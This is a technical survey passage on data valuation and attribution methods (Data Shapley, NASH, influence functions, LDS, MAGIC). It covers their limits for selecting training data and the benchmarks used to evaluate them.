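The highest-valued examples may not form the best training set because many utilities share the same Data Shapley values. A utility assigns a number to each of the $2^n - 1$ non-empty subsets, and Data Shapley reduces these to $n$ numbers. For three clients, it reduces seven numbers to three.

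Different utilities can have the same Data Shapley values. For any group $T$ of two or more examples, let $h_T(S)$ be 1 if $S$ contains exactly one member of $T$ and 0 otherwise. All the Data Shapley values for $h_T$ are 0. Adding an example outside $T$ never changes $h_T$, so those examples get 0. The members of $T$ are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and those scores add up to 0 because the full training set contains more than one member of $T$. Data Shapley is linear in the utility, so adding any multiple of $h_T$ to a utility leaves all the values unchanged.

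To apply this to the three clients, we start from a case where each holds data for a different type of query, and we let $T$ contain clients 1 and 2. Adding $\tfrac13 h_T$ gives the example above, where clients 1 and 2 hold the same data. Subtracting $\tfrac13 h_T$ gives a case where the model needs data from both clients 1 and 2 to answer A and B.

| Training subset | Separate data | Clients 1 and 2 overlap | Clients 1 and 2 need each other |
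|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 or client 2 alone | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Client 3 alone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Clients 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Client 3 with client 1 or 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every client has a value of 1/3 in all three cases, but the best pair differs. In the first case, any pair is best. In the second, the best pair is one that includes client 3. In the third, it is clients 1 and 2.

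The theorem has exceptions. Data Shapley values add up to $U(D) - U(\varnothing)$, so they determine whether the full training set has higher utility than the empty one, and the formal version of the theorem excludes both sets. If there are only two examples, the difference between their values equals the difference in utility between training on one and training on the other.

The paper extends the theorem to other semivalues, including Data Banzhaf and leave-one-out. For leave-one-out, the extension goes too far, because

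$$\Delta_i U - \Delta_j U = U(D \setminus \{j\}) - U(D \setminus \{i\}).$$

Leave-one-out effects therefore determine exactly which single example a buyer should drop from the full set. They provide no such guarantee for dropping two.

The theorem is also less damaging in practice than it first appears, because it covers every conceivable utility, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce, and its proof allows utilities of any size. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, and within that range some Data Shapley values are enough to show that one subset is better than another. An example with a value of 1, for instance, must add 1 to the accuracy of every subset it joins, so any subset with it beats any subset without it. Analysts also often have more information than the values alone. Estimating Data Shapley by retraining, unlike the nearest-neighbour shortcut, gives them the utilities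 of thousands of subsets, which they can compare directly or use to fit a better model of the utility.

### When the highest-valued examples are the right choice

Choosing the $k$ highest-valued examples works most clearly when the data are a mix of clean and corrupted examples. Suppose that replacing a corrupted example with a clean one never lowers the utility, whatever other data are present. Then no corrupted example has a higher Data Shapley value than a clean one. If $k$ equals the number of clean examples, the top $k$ are the clean examples (leaving ties aside), and they form the best subset of that size. This is because any other subset of size $k$ can be turned into the clean set by replacing its corrupted examples with clean ones, one at a time, without ever lowering the utility. The argument doesn't help a buyer who can afford only half of the clean data, because the buyer must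 then choose among clean examples.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* tested this with logistic regression on several datasets, using 200 training examples from each. To see how well selection could do, the researchers drew 50,000 random subsets of each size and recorded the average and highest accuracy of models trained on them. On the original data, choosing the examples with the highest Data Shapley values did only slightly better than the average random subset, and sometimes worse. After the researchers flipped many of the labels, choosing examples this way came close to the best of the 50,000 random subsets or beat it.

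This helps explain why published results on Data Shapley disagree. Researchers often test valuation methods by adding errors to the data, and success on these tests mainly shows that low values identify bad examples. A buyer choosing among reputable suppliers has the harder task of comparing good examples with one another.

The top $k$ are also the best subset for every $k$ if the utility has the form

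$$U(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big),$$

where each example has a fixed weight $w_i$ and $f$ is an increasing function. An example with a larger weight is then always at least as good a choice as one with a smaller weight, so Data Shapley ranks the examples by weight. Some classifiers have this form for a single query. A kernel classifier, for example, lets each training example vote for its own label, with a strength that depends on its similarity to the query, and the answer is right if the votes for the true label prevail. For accuracy over many queries, one set of weights is usually not enough, because an example's vote differs from query to query. When clients 1 and 2 overlap, no such weights exist. Client 1 would need a larger weight than client 3 because it is better on its own, but a smaller one because client 3 is the better partner for client 2.

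Analysts can check how well this form fits using the subset utilities they already computed to estimate Data Shapley. In tests on 200 versions of each dataset, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped, Data Shapley tended to select better training data when the fit was closer. A poor fit was less informative, since Data Shapley sometimes selected well anyway. Comparisons of fit are also less reliable between datasets from different fields.

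Chi and colleagues give a guarantee that covers utilities with diminishing returns, where adding an example never lowers the utility and adds less to a larger subset than to a smaller one it contains. Their curvature $c$ measures how far an example's contribution can shrink:

$$c = 1 - \min_i \frac{U(D) - U(D \setminus \{i\})}{U(\{i\})}.$$

The top $k$ examples under any semivalue then reach at least $(1-c)^2$ of the highest possible utility. If no example's contribution shrinks by more than a tenth, the guarantee is 81%. With the overlapping clients, client 1's contribution shrinks from 2/3 to 0, so $c$ is 1 and the guarantee is 0%, although the worst pair still reaches two thirds of the best accuracy. Since $c$ depends only on the most redundant example, one exact duplicate in a million records reduces the guarantee to 0%. Chi and colleagues consider the bound more useful for explaining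 failures than for predicting success.

They also made the examples of each class more alike by averaging their features. As the examples became interchangeable, the mean accuracy from selecting by Data Shapley fell from 0.74 to 0.60. Averaging may also remove information that any selection method would need, so the selection rule may not explain the whole drop.

### NASH keeps the scores for each query separate

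Tian and colleagues propose a selection method, NASH, that uses the effect of each training example on each validation example. In one dataset, they found two training examples with the same Data Shapley value, 0.0036, but their scores across the individual validation examples had a correlation of only 0.18. The two training examples help with different validation examples.

A subset's support for a query is the sum of its Data Shapley scores for that query. NASH relies on the idea that support predicts whether a model trained on the subset will answer the query correctly, even when the sum of whole-model values predicts accuracy poorly. In the overlapping example, client 1 alone gives A and B a support of 1/2, which is enough for correct answers. Adding client 2 raises the support to 1 but changes no answers.

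The theory behind this assumes that, for a given query, each training example is either good or bad. Adding a good example can make a wrong answer right but never a right answer wrong, while adding a bad example can only make a right answer wrong. Tian and colleagues call this the consistent-player assumption. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier satisfies it exactly, because a new example changes the answer only if it becomes the nearest one, and its label then determines whether the answer is right. Other models can break the assumption, because the effect of an example may depend on what else the model has learned.

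Under the assumption, good examples have non-negative scores and bad ones have non-positive scores. Adding a good example or removing a bad one can therefore only raise the support, and can only keep the answer right or make it right. Suppose we draw a random subset by including each example independently with the same probability. Support and correctness then tend to rise together, so subsets that give the right answer have at least as much support on average as subsets that give the wrong one. (The averages are equal only if every score is 0.)

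Tian and colleagues also claim that a single threshold on the support separates right answers from wrong ones with a small probability of error. This claim is weaker because the proof treats the examples in a subset as independent draws even after fixing whether the answer is right, which makes them dependent. In the overlapping case, for example, a wrong answer on A means that clients 1 and 2 are both absent. They also report an error probability of about 0.4% for a worked example that selects 400 of 2,000 examples, but their formula gives about 50% for the stated numbers. The argument for average support doesn't depend on the threshold claim, but experiments are needed to determine how well a threshold works for a given model.

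If we knew each query's threshold, we could choose the subset that lifts the most queries above theirs. Estimating the thresholds would take many more evaluations, so NASH replaces them with a smooth function $F$ that is the same for every query:

$$\max_{|S|=k}\; \sum_v F\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i(u_v)\Big), \qquad F(x) = -e^{-\lambda x}.$$

This function rises steeply at first and then flattens, so extra support counts for more on a query that has little than on one that already has plenty. The setting $\lambda$ controls how quickly it flattens. Tian and colleagues based the shape on learning curves, where accuracy rises more and more slowly as training data grow. If $F$ were a straight line, NASH would select the same examples as Data Shapley.

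A greedy algorithm then builds the subset. It starts with no examples and repeatedly adds the one that raises the objective most.

### NASH on the three clients

With $\lambda = 2$, and adding 1 to $F$ so that a query without support counts as 0, the first two rounds for the overlapping clients are:

| Candidate | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2, after client 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 1.26 | already chosen |
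| Client 2 | 1.26 | 0.47 |
| Client 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Clients 1 and 2 tie in the first round. Once NASH has picked client 1, client 2 is worth much less because A and B already have support, so NASH picks client 3 next. This gives the best order, which no semivalue could produce. With equal shares of A, B and C, NASH produces this order for every positive $\lambda$.

The value of $\lambda$ matters when the shares differ. With 35% of the queries of type A, 35% of type B and 30% of type C, NASH picks client 3 second only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.58. Below that value, $F$ is so close to a straight line that NASH picks clients 1 and 2, as Data Shapley does.

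NASH fails when the model needs both client 1 and client 2 for A. Data Shapley gives each of them 1/2 for A whether either one is enough or both are needed, so the table of effects is the same as in the overlapping case. NASH therefore again selects client 3 with client 1 or 2, and gets an accuracy of 1/3 instead of the 2/3 that clients 1 and 2 would give. The consistent-player assumption holds in both cases, but the threshold for A differs, and a support of 1/2 is enough only when the clients overlap. NASH's use of a function that flattens amounts to assuming that the first bit of support helps most, which is a sensible guess for data with many near-copies but a poor one for a task that requires several documents at once.

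### How NASH performed

Tian and colleagues tested NASH with logistic regression on three standard datasets, using 200 candidate examples and 2,000 validation examples from each. They then fine-tuned two language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, on larger text datasets to classify film reviews as positive or negative, recognise paraphrases and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They compared NASH with random selection and Data Shapley, and for the language models also with influence functions, TracIn and another attribution method. All of these except random selection kept the highest-scoring examples.

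NASH had the highest validation accuracy at every selection size in all six main experiments. In some of these experiments, Data Shapley did no better than random selection. Data Shapley improved when Tian and colleagues flipped some of the labels, as the theory for mixed data predicts, but NASH still did better.

Both parts of the method appear to matter. Every curved function tested for $F$ beat the straight line, and the exponential one did best. NASH also improved selection with Data Banzhaf and Beta Shapley scores, though Data Shapley scores gave the best results overall. Scores that favour small subsets did well when the selection was small, while scores that favour large subsets did poorly at every selection size.

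When no score is negative, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the highest possible value of the objective, although this doesn't guarantee anything about accuracy. The guarantee doesn't hold if any scores are negative. On one dataset, an estimate of how well diminishing returns held, where 1 is perfect, was −6.28 with all the data and 0.85 without the lowest-valued fifth of the examples. The algorithm still achieved much better objective values than 100,000 random subsets.

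### What the experiments leave open

The evidence for the consistent-player assumption comes from one of the small datasets. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 additions for every pair of a training example and a validation example, and the typical rate of violations was about 0.02%. But adding one example seldom changes the answer to a given query, so a low violation rate across all additions is weak evidence. A better test would measure the violation rate among only the additions that changed the answer. The assumption also needs checking for language models, whose training examples may interact in more complicated ways.

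Tian and colleagues judge the selected subsets by validation accuracy, which they also use to compute the scores. NASH can fit its selection to each validation example more closely than Data Shapley can, so some of its advantage could disappear on new queries. They also compare NASH only with random selection and methods that keep the highest-scoring examples. Other methods that avoid redundant examples, such as BIDS, might perform closer to NASH.

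Given the scores, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples for 5,000 queries took only 53 seconds. Computing the scores takes most of the work. For logistic regression, Tian and colleagues used 500 random orders of the 200 examples, which means evaluating up to 100,000 subsets per dataset. For the language models, they replaced retraining with a faster approximation, and the largest dataset had 25,000 examples, far fewer than the 217 million passages from which DsDm chose pretraining text. At that scale, even a table with one row per passage would be a problem.

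### Avoiding redundancy without Shapley scores

Two other methods choose examples one at a time but don't need Shapley scores. Chi and colleagues treat a training example as covering a validation example if the two have the same label and are close enough, then repeatedly add the training example that covers the most validation examples not yet covered. To set the maximum distance, they measure the utility of random training subsets and pick the distance at which the share of covered validation examples best predicts that utility. They adapted the method to choose 10,000 of 200,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The average score on three benchmarks was 63.9%, compared with 62.8% for random selection and 62.9% for a standard method that scores each example separately by similarity. The standard deviation across three runs was about 0.3 points for each method, so the gain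 is probably real but small.

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, correct the influence function instead. The standard estimate for a group adds up its members' separate effects and therefore counts near-duplicates twice. Let $s_i = H^{-1}g_i$ be the parameter shift from example $i$, and let $g_L$ and $H_L$ be the gradient and curvature of the average loss over the queries. For a model already trained on $n$ examples, the predicted change in that loss from adding example $i$ to a chosen group $S$ is

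$$-\frac{1}{n}\,g_L^{\top}s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j\in S}s_j^{\top}H_L\,s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\,s_i^{\top}H_L\,s_i .$$

The first term is the ordinary influence score. The second is positive if the chosen examples already move the model in a similar direction, which reduces the benefit of adding example $i$. The third depends only on example $i$. Suppose the first term predicts a fall in loss of 0.010 for each of two identical examples, and the third reduces this by 0.003. The second term is 0 for the first copy and 0.006 for the second copy, so adding the first lowers the loss by 0.007 and adding the second lowers it by only another 0.001.

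Two similar examples with different labels can have a negative second term, so the method may favour both, because together they help the model place the boundary between the classes. When Heo and colleagues selected fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, their method beat the other influence and similarity methods on five of seven tasks. Selecting by ordinary influence scores did worse than random selection.

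The same problem arises in finding the group of examples whose removal would change a result most. Examples that have large effects when removed separately may partly cancel each other when removed together. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) studies a method that removes the most influential example, refits the model, recomputes all the scores and repeats. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this method finds the most influential pair when cancellation causes ranking by the original scores to fail. Refitting after each removal is practical for a regression but not for a large language model.

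## How each kind of score is tested

Retraining is also the most direct way to check whether scores are right. Researchers change the training data, retrain the model, and compare the result with what the scores predicted. They test prediction-specific scores on one query at a time, but usually test whole-model values by measuring overall accuracy. A method can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

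### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues introduced the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in 2023 together with TRAK, their gradient-based substitute for datamodels. They didn't want to rely on people judging whether the top-ranked training examples look relevant, because two images can look alike without one affecting the model's output for the other. In their view, good scores should predict how an output changes when the training set changes. The test has five steps:

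1. Draw random training subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the same size, such as half of the data.
2. For each query and each subset, add up the scores of the subset's members. This sum is the predicted output.
3. Train a model on each subset and record its actual output for each query.
4. For each query, compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across the subsets.
5. Average these correlations over the queries.

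With $\tau_{iv}$ for the score of example $i$ on query $v$, $m$ for the number of queries and $\rho$ for the rank correlation, this is

$$\text{LDS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v} \rho\Big(\big\{u_v(S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j}\tau_{iv}\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big).$$

The correlation is 1 if the scores put the subsets in the right order for a query and −1 if they reverse it. For $v_1$ in the three-example classifier, the subsets of size two give:

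| Training subset | Actual output | Sum of Data Shapley scores | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b\}$ | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| $\{a,c\}$ | 1 | 7/6 | 1 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Leave-one-out gets a correlation of 1. Data Shapley gets 0.87 because it predicts different results for the first two subsets, when their results are the same. With subsets of size one, Data Shapley again gets 0.87, but leave-one-out drops to 0.5 because it gives $c$ no credit for labelling $v_1$ correctly on its own. All these scores are exact, so an LDS below 1 doesn't prove that a method has estimated its own quantity badly. Which method gets the higher LDS also depends on the subset size.

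Published LDS figures are therefore comparable only if the settings match. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are enough for a stable figure. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) used 50 subsets, and *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) used 100, or 64 for image-generating diffusion models. Each subset contained half of the training data. *Bergson* (2026), a software library for data attribution, includes the LDS test. For models too large to retrain many times, it instead tests whether the scores can be used to find the training texts that support a made-up fact.

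### Why a perfect LDS doesn't guarantee correct values

Multiplying all of one query's scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order or the order of their sums, so the LDS stays the same. The row means can change a lot. Suppose the training set contains only examples A and B, each subset contains one of them, and the actual outputs equal the correct scores in the first row:

| Scores | A on queries 1 and 2 | B on queries 1 and 2 | Mean for A | Mean for B | LDS |
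|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Query 2 multiplied by 5 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.2, 2.0 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Queries swapped | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −1 |

The second row has a perfect LDS, but it values B at twice as much as A, although A is worth more. Scores on such unequal scales occur in practice, as the fine-tuning experiments with BIDS showed. The third row's means are exactly right, so it would get a perfect result on any test of whole-model values, but it ranks A and B in the wrong order for both queries.

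The LDS can't show whether the signs of the scores are correct either. As with datamodels fitted to subsets of one size, adding a constant to all of a query's scores doesn't change the result. A method could therefore label every training example as helpful, or every one as harmful, and get the same LDS.

Whole-model values can also be tested with the retrained models. The test averages each subset's actual outputs over the queries, then correlates these averages with the sums of the row means. In the table, the correlation is 1 for the correct scores, −1 for the second row and 1 for the third. Deng and colleagues define the usual LDS for a test set as the average of the correlations for single queries, so it doesn't test whole-model values. They also warn that a rank correlation can be high even when the estimated effects differ greatly in size from the true ones. This matters when a payment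 depends on the size of a score.

### MAGIC's near-perfect predictions

On the LDS, TRAK roughly matched datamodels and clearly beat earlier influence-function estimates. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report much higher LDS figures than TRAK's, though in a different setting. They removed a random 1% of the training data instead of half. They also fixed the starting parameters and the order of the data, so training twice on the same subset gives the same model, and random variation between runs no longer limits the LDS.

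MAGIC computes the influence function exactly by differentiating through the entire training run. Starting from the query's output, it works backwards through the training steps and adds up how each example's weight affected the result at each step. MAGIC was compared with two existing methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence function that uses a simplified estimate of the curvature. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than guessing.

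Part of the gap may arise because TRAK predicts the average over training runs, whereas this test measures how well a method predicts one particular run. But someone explaining a deployed model's output often wants to know about that particular run. MAGIC extrapolates in a straight line from the full training set, so its LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. They call it close to optimal among linear methods for small deletions, but it is much less informative about the small subsets that matter for Data Shapley.

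MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. Row means computed from MAGIC's scores should therefore be more trustworthy, at least as estimates of how small deletions would change the average loss, though Ilyas and Engstrom tested only losses on single queries.

Each MAGIC query takes as much compute as three to five training runs. Explaining one CIFAR-10 prediction took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the other two methods were 20 to 100 times slower. But their compute hardly grows with the number of queries, whereas MAGIC would need the compute of at least 30,000 training runs to produce a full table for the 10,000 test images. The average loss over the test set is a single number, so MAGIC could compute whole-model values for it with about as much compute as one query. MAGIC also requires training to respond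 smoothly to small changes in the data weights, so the training procedure may need adjusting.

### Removal and addition curves

A removal curve tests how well whole-model values rank training examples. Researchers delete the highest-valued examples a few at a time, retrain after each deletion and plot the accuracy on test data. If the values are good, accuracy falls faster than with random deletions. An addition curve plots accuracy as researchers add examples instead. If they add the lowest-valued examples first, good values keep accuracy low for as long as possible.

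These curves depend only on the order of the examples, so a ranking could produce an excellent curve even if the values behind it would divide a payment badly. The curves also don't reveal errors in single-query scores that cancel when averaged. For example, swapping the two queries in the earlier table leaves the means, and so the curves, unchanged. Because a removal curve deletes groups of examples, it also has the problem that the highest-valued examples may be substitutes for one another.

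Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenDataVal*, compared eleven valuation methods on nine classification datasets. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples from each dataset and repeated every experiment 50 times. For the removal and addition curves, they first flipped 20% of the training labels. They also tested whether low values identify examples with flipped labels or with random noise in their features. The table gives their overall ratings against random values for seven of the methods:

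| Method | Wrong labels | Noisy features | Removal | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | no better | no better | better | better |
| Influence function | no better | no better | better | better |
| Data Shapley | better | better | much better | much better |
| Data Banzhaf | no better | no better | better | better |
| AME | no better | no better | much better | better |
| LAVA | no better | much better | better | better |
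| Data-OOB | much better | better | no better | much better |

Data Shapley beat random values on all four tests, but it was among the slowest methods and didn't lead in either test of finding noisy data. Data-OOB was the best at finding wrong labels but often did worse than random on removal. AME had the reverse pattern. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method should depend on the task. The results differ partly because adding the lowest-valued examples first tests how well a method recognises bad examples, while removing the highest-valued first tests how well it recognises the most useful ones.

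These ratings also depend on the set-up. Data Banzhaf did no better than random at finding wrong labels here, with 1,000 retrained models per dataset, but it often came first in Wang and Jia's own tests.

Removal can also test explanations if each query gets its own list of examples to remove, as in Ilyas and colleagues' search for data supports. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) removes each query's highest-ranked training examples, retrains, and reports the share of queries the model then gets wrong. On CIFAR-10, TRAK came very close to the paper's own methods. Unlike the LDS, this test checks only the top of each list, which is the part a reader of an explanation sees.

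### Finding wrong labels

To test how well a method finds wrong labels, researchers flip some of the training labels and check whether the scores single out those examples. Like Kwon and Zou, Jiang and colleagues split the values into two clusters and flagged the lower one. On a physics dataset with 20% of labels flipped, Data-OOB had an F1 of 0.65, the next best method had 0.53 and random values had 0.29. (Flagging half of the examples at random would find half of the wrong labels and be right a fifth of the time, which also gives an F1 of 0.29.)

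Data-OOB does well on this test without measuring an example's effect on any prediction, which shows how little the test has to do with explaining predictions. It trains many models on random samples of the data and gives an example a low value if the models trained without it tend to predict a different label. Mislabeled examples therefore tend to get low values, but so do unusual examples with correct labels.

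Gradient methods usually look for mislabelled examples using self-influence, an example's effect on its own prediction. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* flips 10% of the labels and reports the chance that a random mislabelled example has a higher self-influence than a random clean one. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) uses self-influence for the same purpose. Both papers also describe the LDS, which tests scores other than self-influence.

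If every training example also serves as a query, the effects of examples on queries form a square table, and self-influence uses only its diagonal. For CIFAR-10, the diagonal has 50,000 of the table's 2.5 billion entries, and none of them concerns a new query. A method could therefore get the diagonal right, fill the rest of the table with random numbers and still find every wrong label, even though its explanations of new predictions would be worthless.

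In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the influence function scored each example by its effect on validation accuracy, and these scores were no better than random values at identifying wrong labels. One wrong label among 1,000 examples probably changes overall accuracy too little to stand out from noise, even if it strongly affects the model's prediction for that example. A poor result on this test is therefore weak evidence against using a method for explanations.

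Deng and colleagues question whether this test is relevant to data attribution, because it relies on self-influence. Park and colleagues accept such tasks as useful proxies, but think the results may depend too much on the details of the task. For someone who wants to clean a dataset, though, finding wrong labels is the goal itself.

### Comparisons across tasks for language models

*DATE-LM* compares methods on practical tasks rather than by the LDS, which would take hundreds of retrainings. One task, choosing fine-tuning data, is close to whole-model valuation because it needs one ranking for a whole target benchmark. Another, fact tracing, tests explanations of single predictions. For each fact the model outputs, a method must find the training texts the model learned it from. To stop methods from succeeding by matching words, *DATE-LM* replaces names in the training texts, for example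 Microsoft with Google, so that the model learns a false fact.

A further task is to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. In the harder version, the harmless data include safe refusals of unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. The table shows results for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. The first column averages accuracy over three benchmarks, and the other two use measures on which 1 is perfect:

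| Method | Choosing fine-tuning data | Finding unsafe data, harder version | Fact tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 61.8% | – | – |
| BM25 (shared words) | 60.7% | – | 0.31 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 62.1% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of gradients | 60.6% | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 61.2% | 0.37 | 0.49 |

Gradient similarity tied for the best result on fact tracing but chose worse fine-tuning data than random selection did, so picking a method by its fact-tracing score could have led to a worse model. The similarity of internal representations did well in all three columns, although it doesn't estimate any effect of training. Its lead over random selection was small, and with a smaller model, Pythia-1B, it traced facts less well than any of the gradient methods. The refusals made all the attribution methods less accurate at finding unsafe data but hardly affected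 WildGuard, a classifier built to recognise unsafe text, which scored 0.82.

Fact-tracing results also depend heavily on the benchmark's design. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a 4-billion-parameter model and varied one property of the training data at a time. They measured the share of a fact's $N$ supporting documents that a method ranked in its top $N$. On one task, as $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the queries reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. Throughout, BM25 did well because the facts contained distinctive words, and the similarity of internal representations did badly. Both results differ from those in *DATE-LM*.

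Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the way methods combine scores for single tokens. Only a few tokens carry the fact, and the combined scores of the others outweigh theirs. The usual loss also multiplies each token's gradient by $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token, so tokens the model predicts confidently get low scores. Removing that factor and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share for a simple gradient method from 0.01 to 1.00 in one setting. Removing the factor also improved results in retraining tests on an existing benchmark.

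A document that states a fact may have little effect on the model, especially if 49 others state it too. So some of the decline with more documents could reflect smaller true effects. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment in which Park and colleagues removed the texts that BM25, TRAK or the benchmark's labels identified, then retrained the model. Removing TRAK's choices had the larger effect, even though BM25 is often better at finding texts that state the fact.

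No method does best on both kinds of test in these comparisons. *OpenDataVal* and *DATE-LM* don't compute the LDS, and neither includes MAGIC, which has the highest LDS figures reported here. A fair comparison would use one set of retrained models to measure both the LDS and the accuracy of the row means, then plot removal curves for the same scores.
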